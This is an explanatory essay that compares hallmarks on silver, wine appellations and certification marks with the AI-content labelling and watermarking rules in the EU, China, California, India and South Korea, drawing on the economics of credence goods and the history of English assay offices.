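# What hallmarks, appellations and certification marks teach about mandatory AI content labels

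## What does a mark of origin do for a buyer?

A mark of origin is a sign put on a thing to vouch for its source, its composition or how it was made. Assay offices, which test precious metal, have struck such marks on English silver for nearly seven centuries. Winegrowers use protected place names for much the same purpose, and charities and trade bodies license badges for coffee, timber and websites. Since August 2026, European Union law has also required marks on some images, sound, video and text produced by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In all these cases, the seller or publisher knows something that the buyer or audience cannot easily find out.

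A silver spoon is a simple example. It is made of an alloy, a mixture of silver and something cheaper, and according to the Edinburgh Assay Office's *What is a Hallmark?* nobody can judge the proportions by sight or touch. A laboratory could measure them, but few people pay for a test. The buyer may use the spoon for twenty years and never learn whether the silver was 925 parts in a thousand, the sterling standard, or 800.

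A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they judge by consuming. A bottle of wine can be both an experience good and a credence good, since the drinker learns how it tastes but never learns where the grapes grew.

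*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "credence good". In the first, customers do not know what they need, as when a mechanic tells a driver that the gearbox needs replacing. In the second, buyers know what they want, such as organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats, but cannot observe whether they got it. Marks of origin mostly deal with the second problem.

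### What happens without a mark

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, judged that probably no other article had contributed as much to its field.

Some invented prices illustrate the argument. Suppose that half the spoons on a market are sterling and half are silver plate, and that they look alike. Buyers will pay up to £100 for sterling and £20 for plate. Owners will accept no less than £80 for sterling and £10 for plate. If buyers could see the difference, both kinds would sell. Since they cannot, a sensible buyer offers at most the average, £60, for any spoon. Owners of sterling refuse, and buyers, realising that only plate is left, then offer no more than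 £20. No sterling sells, although every sterling spoon had a buyer willing to pay £20 more than its owner wanted.

At these prices, the average offer reaches £80 once three quarters of the spoons are sterling, so the market survives if up to a quarter are plate and fails if more are.

Akerlof's model has equal numbers of cars at every quality, from worthless to excellent. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should be sold. But owners sell only if the price is more than their car is worth to them. At £1,000, the cars on offer are worth between nothing and £1,000 to their owners, or £500 on average, so they are worth £750 on average to buyers, who won't pay £1,000. If the price drops to £750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at any price, so trade stops altogether.

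Akerlof chose cars for clarity and made no claim to realism, and the complete collapse of his market depends on the numbers he used. If buyers had valued the cars at more than twice what their owners did, trade would have continued. His more lasting point is that dishonesty does harm beyond the money cheated buyers lose, because it also prevents honest trade. He also shows that the harm comes from one side knowing more than the other, since the cars would still sell if owners knew as little about each one as buyers did.

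Akerlof lists several ways markets cope with uncertainty about quality: guarantees, brand names, chains of restaurants or hotels, and licences for doctors and lawyers. A brand works because a disappointed customer can stop buying it. That remedy is weak for a credence good, because the customer may never find out that the quality was poor. The buyer of the spoon needs someone else to check its quality and a mark on the spoon showing the result.

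In the invented market, suppose an honest tester stamps sterling spoons for £5 each. Stamped spoons now sell for up to £100 and unstamped ones for £20, so the owners of sterling return to the market. But if the stamp costs more than £20, it cancels their gain from the sale and they stay out. The stamp also creates a temptation to forge it, since a false one raises the price of a plated spoon by up to £80.

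Information may not be enough unless someone is responsible for its accuracy. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants in which, as in gearbox repair, sellers knew what a customer needed and the customer did not. In some versions the seller was liable, meaning obliged to supply a quality good enough for the need. In others the customer could verify which quality the seller had supplied, and the seller could charge only for that. Theory predicted that either rule would make the market efficient, but liability made a large difference and verifiability at best a small one. A buyer who already knows that she wants sterling can make better use of information than these customers could. Still, the result is a reason to ask of any mark who pays if it turns out to be false.

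### Three old marks and three new ones

A hallmark is a stamp struck on precious metal after an official test of its purity. In Britain it has three compulsory parts: the registered mark of the maker or other sponsor, a number for the purity of the metal, and the symbol of the office that tested it. According to the Goldsmiths' Company's *A Field Guide to Hallmarking*, the stamp ties the result to the piece that the office tested. Shops may not describe an article above a small weight as silver unless it has a hallmark, according to the British Hallmarking Council's (2025) notice for display to customers.

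An appellation, such as Champagne, is a place name that the law reserves for goods made in a set area by set methods. A certification mark, such as the Fairtrade badge on coffee, is a sign that its owner lets others use if their goods meet the owner's standard. Trade mark law in the EU and the United States bars the owner from trading in the goods it certifies.

A visible AI label is a notice, seen or heard, that someone made or altered the content with AI. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that software can detect. Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Software that reads them checks the signer against a trust list of signers whose records it accepts as valid.

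| Mark | Who applies it | Who pays | Who checks | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmark | The assay office, beside the sponsor's own mark | The maker or seller who submits the article | The assay office tests the metal; an outside official inspects the office | Shoppers, dealers, valuers |
| Appellation | Growers and makers in the area | Mostly the growers and makers | A public authority, or a control body it approves | Shoppers |
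| Certification mark | The seller, under licence | The seller | The mark's owner, or auditors it approves | Shoppers |
| Visible label | The publisher of the content | The publisher | Nobody beforehand; regulators may afterwards | Viewers, listeners, readers |
| Watermark | The firm that supplies the AI system | That firm | Nobody beforehand; regulators may afterwards | Detection software, often the same firm's |
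| Content Credentials | Whoever signs the file, such as a camera maker or an AI firm | The signer | Software checks the signature; nobody need check the statement | Software, which can display the record to a person |

In all three old systems the seller pays for the check, directly or indirectly, which makes the marks less reassuring than their age might suggest. British assay offices charge for their work under the *Hallmarking Act 1973* (1973), up to £25 an article according to the British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025). The four offices also provide all the funding for the council that supervises them. Sheffield Assay Office's *Government Commitment to Hallmarking Confirmed Despite Abolishment of BHC* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the government announced plans to abolish the council and move its work into the business department.

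The old marks and AI content labels differ in the column on checking. Someone other than the maker tests the metal of a hallmarked spoon before it reaches the shop, but nobody does the equivalent for a picture. A valid signature on Content Credentials establishes only who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, so the signer may still have been wrong or lying.

### The provider as assay office

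Lawyers have already compared silver with AI content in some detail, prompted by the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 to help firms meet the EU's labelling duties. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes duties for two groups. Providers, which supply AI systems, must make the output detectable by machine. Deployers, the people or firms that use those systems, must disclose certain content to the public.

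DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (July 2026) compares the provider to the assay office that strikes the mark, the deployer to the silversmith who sells the finished piece, and the reader to the shopper who turns the spoon over to look for the mark. Signed metadata, which Content Credentials contain, corresponds to the legible punch mark. The watermark corresponds to a mark deep in the metal and is meant to survive if the metadata is lost.

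DLA Piper usefully names four virtues of the hallmark: everyone uses the same symbols, forgers find it hard to copy, it survives handling, and people can learn to read it. Any AI mark needs all four. DLA Piper also points out that a mark must last through a chain of owners, and that three suppliers in a row may each assume another has dealt with the marking.

The first pairing is weak because an AI provider marks its own output, and often supplies the tool that reads the mark as well. By DLA Piper's own account, the hallmark is hard to forge because an independent assay office controls the striking. An assay office neither makes nor sells the goods it marks. Even when a British office opens a branch on a manufacturer's premises, as the council permits, the branch belongs to the office.

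The sponsor's mark on the spoon is a better match for the provider's mark. The *Hallmarking Act 1973* requires it on an article before it goes to the assay office. It identifies who is answerable for the piece but proves nothing about the silver. The AI watermark in the EU scheme does a similar job, but the scheme has no equivalent of the assay.

How much the lack of an independent tester matters depends on what the provider might lie about. A silversmith has an obvious motive to pass off poor metal as good, so someone else has to test it. An AI provider has little to gain from falsely marking its output as AI-made, and it needs no test to know that its own system produced a picture. It does more harm that no outsider checks for unmarked output or confirms that the marks are as durable as the provider claims.

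### Testing again, and wanting the mark

If the hallmark on a silver spoon wears off, or a buyer suspects that it is false, any assay office can test the metal again. Other marks certify facts that leave little or no trace in the goods. Chemists can sometimes tell where a wine came from, but an appellation rests largely on vineyard maps and cellar records, and no examination of a tin of tuna will show how the boat treated dolphins. AI content is closer to the tuna. Once a picture has lost its watermark and metadata, software can estimate from its appearance whether a machine made it, but no test can settle the matter.

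Marks also differ in whether the seller wants them. Owners of sterling spoons want the hallmark because it raises the price, and Champagne winegrowers want the name. Shoppers can then treat a missing mark as a bad sign. Lecture notes from MIT describe a related idea, the "full disclosure principle", as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's. Under this principle, sellers with something good to reveal will reveal it, and buyers draw conclusions about the rest.

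Unlike a hallmark, an AI label often marks the product that buyers value less. DLA Piper likens it to notice that a spoon is electroplated rather than sterling. In the invented market, suppose the law makes sellers stamp "plated" on plated spoons and leaves sterling bare. A seller who leaves the stamp off still gains £80, and no longer needs a forged punch. If enough sellers do the same that fewer than three quarters of the bare spoons are sterling, the owners of sterling again leave the market. Where readers think less of AI-made pictures, publishers face the same temptation to leave off the label. Content Credentials can act as either kind of mark, since a press photographer may be glad to sign a genuine photograph, while somebody passing off an invented one would rather attach nothing.

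Any mark of origin, old or new, faces four tests:

- On fraud, the test is whether people can cheaply put the mark on goods that have not earned it, or keep it off goods that must carry it.
- On the cost of enforcement, it is how much someone must spend on finding and punishing breaches before most sellers obey.
- On certifier capture, it is whether the body that checks comes to serve the firms it checks instead of the public that relies on it, a danger Akerlof touched on in warning that institutions built to cure the lemons problem can gather too much power.
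- On comprehension, it is whether people notice the mark and take it to mean what it does mean.

Even a careful reader can mistake a hallmark for a sign of where an object was made. A British hallmark guarantees the purity of the metal, not the place of manufacture, as the London Assay Office (2019) points out on a notice for shops. An anchor on a spoon is the mark of the Birmingham office, but the spoon may have been made elsewhere.

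## What must be labelled as AI-made today, and by whom?

Like a hallmark, an AI label has a narrow meaning, and labelled content may still be true or false, lawful or unlawful. Laws in the EU, China, California, India and South Korea now require some form of label or hidden mark. All of these laws bind firms that supply AI systems. Some also bind the person who posts the content, the platform that carries it or, in California from 2028, the maker of the camera that took a genuine photograph.

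The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, current to 27 July 2026, has seven paragraphs, and four of them impose duties:

- Paragraph 1 makes providers design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
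- Paragraph 2 makes providers put a mark that software can read into the images, sound, video and text their systems produce.
- Paragraph 3 makes deployers tell people when a system is reading their emotions, or sorting them into categories, from biometric data such as their faces.
- Paragraph 4 makes deployers disclose deepfakes and some published text to the public.

Paragraph 5 requires the information to be clear and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or the content. Paragraph 6 preserves other disclosure laws, and paragraph 7 provides for codes of practice. Only paragraphs 2 and 4 concern marks on content.

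### The provider's hidden mark

Paragraph 2 requires the marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technology allows, taking account of cost and the type of content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these words. An effective mark lets people tell AI output from other content, and a reliable one does so accurately under normal conditions. A robust mark still works after both ordinary changes to the file and deliberate attacks. An interoperable mark works across different firms' systems. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

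The Commission reads the paragraph as requiring providers both to mark the output and to make the mark detectable. A provider that embeds a watermark but offers no way to read it is in breach. Both duties also apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, and to providers of open-source AI systems.

Several kinds of output need no mark, including computer code, single words and captions, messages that pass only between machines, and technical material that stays within a company. The Act also exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. Under the Commission's reading, correcting grammar or removing noise from a recording is exempt, but summarising an article or deleting a person from a photograph can require a mark.

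### The deployer's visible notice

Far less content needs a label that people can see. Paragraph 4 covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, things, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, so an invented person counts if such a person could plausibly exist. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. An AI video of a realistic politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

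The deployer must disclose a deepfake in a way that people notice without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark does not fulfil the deployer's duty. For example, a newspaper that publishes a cloned voice needs an audible or visible notice even if the sound file already contains a watermark.

The Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The Act does not require these people to label their deepfakes, although the provider of the software must still mark the file. The exclusion ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity.

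If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter duty applies to a film with a digitally de-aged actor, but not to a teleshopping-style video in which simulated customers praise a product, because the video's purpose is to sell. The Commission wants the normal label on works that both inform and entertain.

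For text, the duty covers only what a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. A novel needs no label, nor does a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. Text on these matters is also exempt if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, provided somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

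The European Commission tries to keep this exception narrow. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check does not count. If AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to reach them. Still, a newspaper whose editors properly check every AI-written article never has to tell its readers that AI wrote the articles. The law accepts a responsible editor instead of a label, and the editor's role resembles that of the sponsor's mark on silver, which identifies someone answerable.

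Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50, but the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Separately, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks they create. Prominently marking deceptive images, sound and video is one of the measures they may choose. Unlike Article 50, this measure also covers fakes made without AI.

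### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with paragraph 2. Deployers and providers of new systems got no extra time. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but AI text generated earlier does if somebody publishes it on or after that date.

A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion risks up to €3 billion. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone may complain to them.

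A label does not make unlawful content lawful. A ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Breaking the ban carries the higher fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify which marks are good enough, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out detailed commitments, with one section for providers and another for deployers. Independent experts drafted the code. Firms can choose whether to sign it, but the law binds them either way.

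According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same the next day. As a result, authorities will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may reduce a fine because of their commitments, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Firms that don't sign must show that their own methods comply. The Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the Code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

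Under the Code's section for providers, most images, sound and video should carry two layers of marking, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. The first layer is signed metadata stating whether AI made or altered the content, and the second is a watermark. The Code names no product for the metadata, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, the only technology that meets the criteria.

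Plain text cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, needs no watermark. That is about 150 words of English, longer than most social media posts. The limit reflects current technique, and the Code's drafters expect it to fall. Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

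Signatories must also offer a free detection tool. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users, but never regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a provider may restrict its text watermark detector to verified experts. Each provider's detector ordinarily finds only that provider's watermark, so a reader with a suspicious picture might have to try dozens of detectors. The Code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a remedy, such as a shared detector or a public signal in the file that points to the right detector.

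Signatories promise to preserve existing metadata, as far as they can, when their systems process a file. Their terms must forbid users to deliberately remove or tamper with it, and signatories may not market tools designed to defeat the marks. Makers of open-source systems need only mention the matter in their documentation. These are promises and contract terms, but Article 50 does not ban removing a mark.

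The Code asks providers to test their own marks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories measure their marks against internal benchmarks. They may invite independent experts, and authorities may review the results.

For deployers, the Code offers a common EU icon built around the letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a third is plain. Deployers may design their own icon, but it must normally use the same two letters. People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. A video should show it at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the beginning. For art, the deployer may put the notice in the credits, in an exhibition leaflet or on the entrance ticket.

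By 18 November 2026 the European Commission had listed 266 signatories to the Code, 103 of them for the providers' section and 219 for the deployers'. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed as providers but not as deployers. The list did not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe or Midjourney. The total is a poor measure of how much published content the Code covers, because the deployers range from Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania to very small consultancies, and the advertising agency McCann is listed seven times, once for each of seven city offices.

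### China, California, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them jointly with three other government bodies. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical details. Providers must put visible labels on content such as synthetic voices, generated faces and text that imitates a human writer. They must also add a hidden record of their name or code and a reference number for the content to the file's metadata.

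The standard is more specific than the EU's Code. Label text on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, and a video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start. Audio may carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then tell the user that they are responsible for labelling it, and keep a record for at least six months.

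China also makes platforms look for marks. If a platform finds the hidden record in a file, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no record but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a record nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity.

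California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025. The amendment moved the first duties from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. They apply to providers whose publicly available systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

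The amendment set later dates for others. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check uploaded files for provenance data in widely used formats, let users see it, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly supply ones that lack the required disclosures. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must give users of new products the option of a signed record that a device captured the picture or sound, and must embed such records by default where technically feasible. California therefore requires a mark for genuine recordings as well as for AI ones. The penalty is $5,000 per breach, and each day counts as a new breach.

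India's amended rules for internet intermediaries, meaning services that carry or host other people's content, took effect on 20 February 2026. The amendments cover realistic synthetic images, video and sound, but not plain text or routine editing done in good faith. A service whose tools make such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or a similar mark, as far as technology allows. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that labels cover a tenth of the picture. Social media services with at least five million registered users in India must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads.

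Unusually, a service in India that fails in these duties can lose its legal immunity for what its users post, and so face liability for that content.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, binds businesses that develop AI or offer products built on it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and they must mark its output. A machine-readable mark can suffice for ordinary output if the user also receives a notice. Realistic fakes need a disclosure that people can plainly recognise, though art may use a lighter form. A studio that only uses someone else's AI tool to make a film counts as a user and has no labelling duty. Businesses that fail to give the advance notice or to obey a correction order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised at least a year without fines.

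The table gives the EU rules as they stood in December 2026, and the other laws as adopted or amended on the dates above.

| Law | Who must act | Visible or hidden mark | Platform duty | Ban on removal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers; professional deployers | Hidden on most output; visible on deepfakes and some text | None in Article 50; the Digital Services Act may require measures of the largest | None in the Act; signatories of the Code forbid it in their terms | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
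| China, 2025 measures | Providers, platforms, app stores, users who post | Both | Look for marks and label accordingly | Yes, for everyone, including suppliers of tools | Under other laws |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users; platforms and download sites from 2027; device makers from 2028 | Hidden; visible at the user's choice | Detect and show provenance data from 2027 | Platforms may not knowingly strip data; licensees must keep the marking function | $5,000 per breach per day |
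| India, 2026 rules | Services that offer AI tools; large social media | Both | Ask users, check and label | Services may not allow it | Possible loss of immunity for users' content |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer it to users | Either, with a notice; plain disclosure for realistic fakes | None as such | None | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |

### What the laws leave out

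The largest gap is models that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker publishes the trained numbers that make it work, and produce pictures without contacting a company. The European Commission says a complete AI system must mark its output even if the system is free, but it only encourages makers of bare models and other components to help. Even if a complete system includes a watermark function, the person running it may be able to remove that function.

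Suppose that somebody in Lyon downloads a bare model, generates a video of a politician taking a bribe and posts it for fun. Under Article 50, nobody clearly has to tell viewers that the video is fake. The model's maker does not have to mark it, the person in Lyon does not have to label it as a deployer because the purpose is personal, and the platform only transmits it. An authority could argue that whoever turns the model into a working system becomes its provider, but it would first have to find that person. Other laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply, and the largest platforms must deal with systemic risks.

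The same video would face more checks elsewhere. In China, the person posting it must declare that it is AI-made, and the platform must look for traces of AI. In India, large services must ask users whether a video is AI-made and then check the answer. Both systems depend on honest users or on software that can recognise unmarked AI content. The European Commission's Code describes such software as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. California's threshold of a million users excludes most small systems, but from 2027 its rule for download sites may cover some of the open ones.

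Other omissions are deliberate. California and India leave out plain text, and the EU's Code exempts short text. The EU requires no label on text that an editor has checked, or on deepfakes from before August 2026. Article 50 does not cover images forged by hand in an ordinary image editor, however convincing they are. People in the EU therefore cannot assume that an unlabelled picture is a photograph, even if every firm has obeyed the law.

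## How did hallmarking stop forged marks and dishonest testers?

English law has required silver to pass an independent test since 1300. The lasting difficulty was to keep the testers honest and to keep the punches used to stamp the marks out of other people's hands. Parliament and the guilds dealt with these problems piecemeal, often during trade disputes.

### From the shop to the hall

Paris had written rules for its goldsmiths by 1260. Edward I borrowed their gold standard when he regulated the English trade in 1300, requiring gold of the "touch of Paris", which was 19.2 carats, and silver of sterling quality. According to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *History of Hallmarking*, senior goldsmiths went from shop to shop, tested the work and stamped a leopard's head on silver that passed. No vessel was to leave its maker without this mark.

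The leopard's head did not identify the maker, so an ordinance of 1363 required each goldsmith to add a mark of his own. The wardens could then trace a bad piece to a workshop, but not to the person who had wrongly passed it. In 1478 Parliament made the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild, liable for penalties if its Touch Warden, the officer in charge of testing, marked metal below standard. In response, the Company hired an assayer to test wares every week at Goldsmiths' Hall under the warden's supervision. It also added a letter that changed each year, which identified the warden responsible for each piece.

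The Company set up regular testing only once it had to pay for mistakes, which fits what Dulleck and colleagues found about liability in their laboratory market. The date letter also hindered forgers, because a false punch with one year's letter could not be used to pass off new goods the next year.

The Crown could threaten the standard as well as protect it. Henry VIII began to debase the coinage in 1542, and in 1544 two of his men appeared in the assay office. The lion mark, still the symbol of English sterling, also dates from 1544, though no record explains why it was introduced. The king then ordered the Company to surrender its charter, which it kept only because he died in 1547.

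### What happened to a piece of silver

By the 1850s the routine was settled enough for *Household Words*, Charles Dickens's weekly magazine, to follow one piece through it. In the account, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces, an apprentice carries the piece from a Clerkenwell workshop to Goldsmiths' Hall with his master's registered mark already on it. The piece is unfinished because polishing comes after stamping. In 1784 the government had tried a special mark on finished goods for export, but withdrew it the following July after complaints of damage.

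Weighers record the weight and work out the fee and tax. Drawers, who must have served a seven-year apprenticeship to a goldsmith, check that the parts belong together and that the maker has not used too much solder, which is poorer metal than the parts it joins. They then scrape a few fragments from the surface, or scrape every part if they suspect some are worse than others. They take more care with a maker who has cheated before.

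The drawers wrapped the scrapings in a packet, put a private number on it and placed it in a box. An assayer then tested the metal without knowing whose it was. A maker with a friend among the assayers therefore gained nothing unless a drawer told the friend which packet to favour. A corrupt drawer was more dangerous because he could put better silver in the packet.

The classic test for silver is cupellation. The assayer weighs the scrapings, wraps them in lead and melts them in a cupel, a small cup of bone ash. The lead and copper turn into oxides that soak into the cup, leaving the silver as a bead. The assayer then divides the weight of the bead by the weight of the scrapings to get the purity.

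If the metal passed, the drawers stamped the article. If it failed, the office kept the article overnight, tested it again, and broke it up if it failed a second time. A maker who disputed the result could pay a shilling for a third and final trial. When the office broke up an article, the maker got the metal back but lost his labour.

The office kept some of the scrapings, which the trade called the diet, so that someone could later check the assayer's work. In 1701, *An Act for appointing Wardens and Assay Masters for assaying Wrought Plate* ("wrought plate" meant articles of solid silver or gold) set out the procedure for five new provincial offices. According to the text on British History Online, the assayer could take eight grains from each troy pound, or one part in 720. Half of this went into a box with three locks, whose keys the wardens and the assayer held. The Lord Chancellor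 could call for the box every year, and the Royal Mint then tested the diet as it tested samples of the coinage.

London had an easier arrangement. The Company's own practical members melted and tested a sample of the year's scrapings, while the Mint tested those of Birmingham and Sheffield. According to the magazine's account on Dickens Journals Online, the assayer there paid out of his own pocket if the metal fell below standard. The outside check survives in another form, and an official called the King's Assay Master now inspects the British offices, including London's.

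### What cheating was worth

Sterling contains 11 ounces 2 pennyweight of silver in each troy pound of 12 ounces. An ounce is 20 pennyweight, so that is 222 parts in 240, or 92.5%. Suppose that an assayer passes metal that is 2 pennyweight short. It contains 220 parts in 240, or about 91.7%, and no buyer could see the difference. On 1,000 ounces of finished wares, the maker saves 8.3 ounces of silver and puts in copper instead. The Mint's price for sterling in the eighteenth century was 5 shillings and 2 pence an ounce, which makes the saving worth about £2 6s. (A pound had 20 shillings, and a shilling 12 pence.)

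The maker's saving was small beside the assayer's penalty. Under the act of 1701, an assayer who marked bad metal as good forfeited double the value of the wares. For 1,000 ounces, that came to about £517 for the silver alone. Even if the maker gave him the whole saving as a bribe, the assayer would lose on average once the chance of discovery reached one in 200. The company that had elected him forfeited £50 if the Mint found deceit in the diet, and a claimant could recover the money from any one member.

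But somebody had to discover the fraud, and the yearly trial was better at detecting an assayer who routinely passed substandard silver than one who did so occasionally. If he passed everything 2 pennyweight in the pound short, the scrapings would be short by the same amount. If he did this for only one piece in a hundred, and all the pieces weighed the same, the average would fall by a fiftieth of a pennyweight in the pound. That is less than one part in 10,000, far too little for such a trial to show. The trial also depended on what the assayer put in the box. The act made him swear to add only silver he had scraped from wares he had passed, but the locks could not stop him from adding other silver before the box was shut.

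The act therefore gave half of each forfeit to the Crown and half to whoever sued for it, so a rival goldsmith could profit from exposing a false mark.

Silver below the sterling standard harms buyers who cannot tell that it is short, because they pay the sterling price for it. One member of Parliament argued in 1773 that metal 2 pennyweight short did the public no harm, because it sold for proportionately less. Sir George Savile, who sat for Yorkshire, replied that in that case everyone should be allowed to cheat, and another speaker asked whether silver buyers were supposed to carry a magnet and a hydrostatic balance.

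### Goldsmiths a long way from London

Hallmarking barely worked outside London for its first four centuries. A statute of 1300 told each town to send a goldsmith to London to learn the standard, and one of 1423 allowed seven provincial towns, including Newcastle upon Tyne, to have their own marks. According to the historian Margaret Gill, two London wardens rode 220 miles in seven days in August 1635 to search the goldsmiths' shops during Newcastle's fair. They tested the wares, broke up those that failed and fined the owners. Thomas Bishop, mainly a shopkeeper, had to pay £8 for goods he had not made. He pursued his supplier, who then pursued the two men who had made them.

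Such journeys were too rare to change much. About forty years later William Badcock, who wrote a guide for buyers of gold and silver, complained that the magistrates of the seven towns neglected their duty and that the London wardens seldom searched the country. He also said that London makers sent silver to the provinces that was as bad as any made there.

When Newcastle had no assay office, its goldsmiths marked their wares as they saw fit. Properly stamped London silver carried four marks, so they also struck four, repeating punches to make up the number. Some used a lion like the one on London sterling but facing the other way, although Gill allows that this may have been a shop sign. These marks did not copy an official punch and were no evidence of the metal's quality, but they could have misled a buyer who had learned that good silver has four marks.

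In 1696 Parliament raised the legal standard for silver wares from 92.5% to about 95.8%, to stop silversmiths from melting down the coinage. The act specified only London's marks, which implied that every goldsmith in the country had to send his work there, but most did not. When the London wardens prosecuted five Newcastle goldsmiths in 1699, one of them began sending silver to London. Francis Batty, a competitor they had not prosecuted, adopted the new style of maker's mark and struck it four times.

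Parliament then brought the testers closer to the makers through the act of 1701, which set up assay offices in York, Exeter, Bristol, Chester and Norwich. Newcastle's goldsmiths petitioned for one too, because they worked mostly to order and pieces sent to York, 60 miles away, took at least a fortnight to come back. They got their office in 1702 and elected Francis Batty as its first assay master. He was apparently the man who had been striking his own mark four times.

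### The quarrel of 1773

Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, also complained about the distance to an assay office. The nearest was in Chester, a round trip of 144 miles. Quickenden, in *Boulton and Fothergill Silver*, says Boulton was the first in the area to make silver on a large scale. In 1771 Boulton told the Earl of Shelburne that two silver candlesticks were late because the office had damaged them by packing them badly. Birmingham City Council's *Trading in silver* notes that the archives hold no letter from Boulton to his Chester agent about the damage, so he may have made up the story to win the earl's support.

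Sheffield and Birmingham petitioned the House of Commons for their own assay offices on 1 and 2 February 1773. The London wardens and goldsmiths responded with their own petitions, in which they predicted "various Frauds and Deceits" in the two towns. They had some reason to worry about Birmingham, which was known for cheap metal trinkets and made large amounts of silver-plated copper that a dishonest maker could stamp and sell as sterling. But one manufacturer gave evidence that London traders had asked him to put illegal stamps on plated goods.

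Boulton replied in a memorial to members of the Commons, which Revolutionary Players' *Matthew Boulton and the Formation of Birmingham Assay Office* summarises. He argued that Birmingham was not close to any large market for silver, so it could take trade from other towns only by working better and more cheaply. Those towns, he said, should compete on price and quality instead of relying on old privileges. Makers also resented having to send new designs to London for a hallmark, because rivals there might see and copy them.

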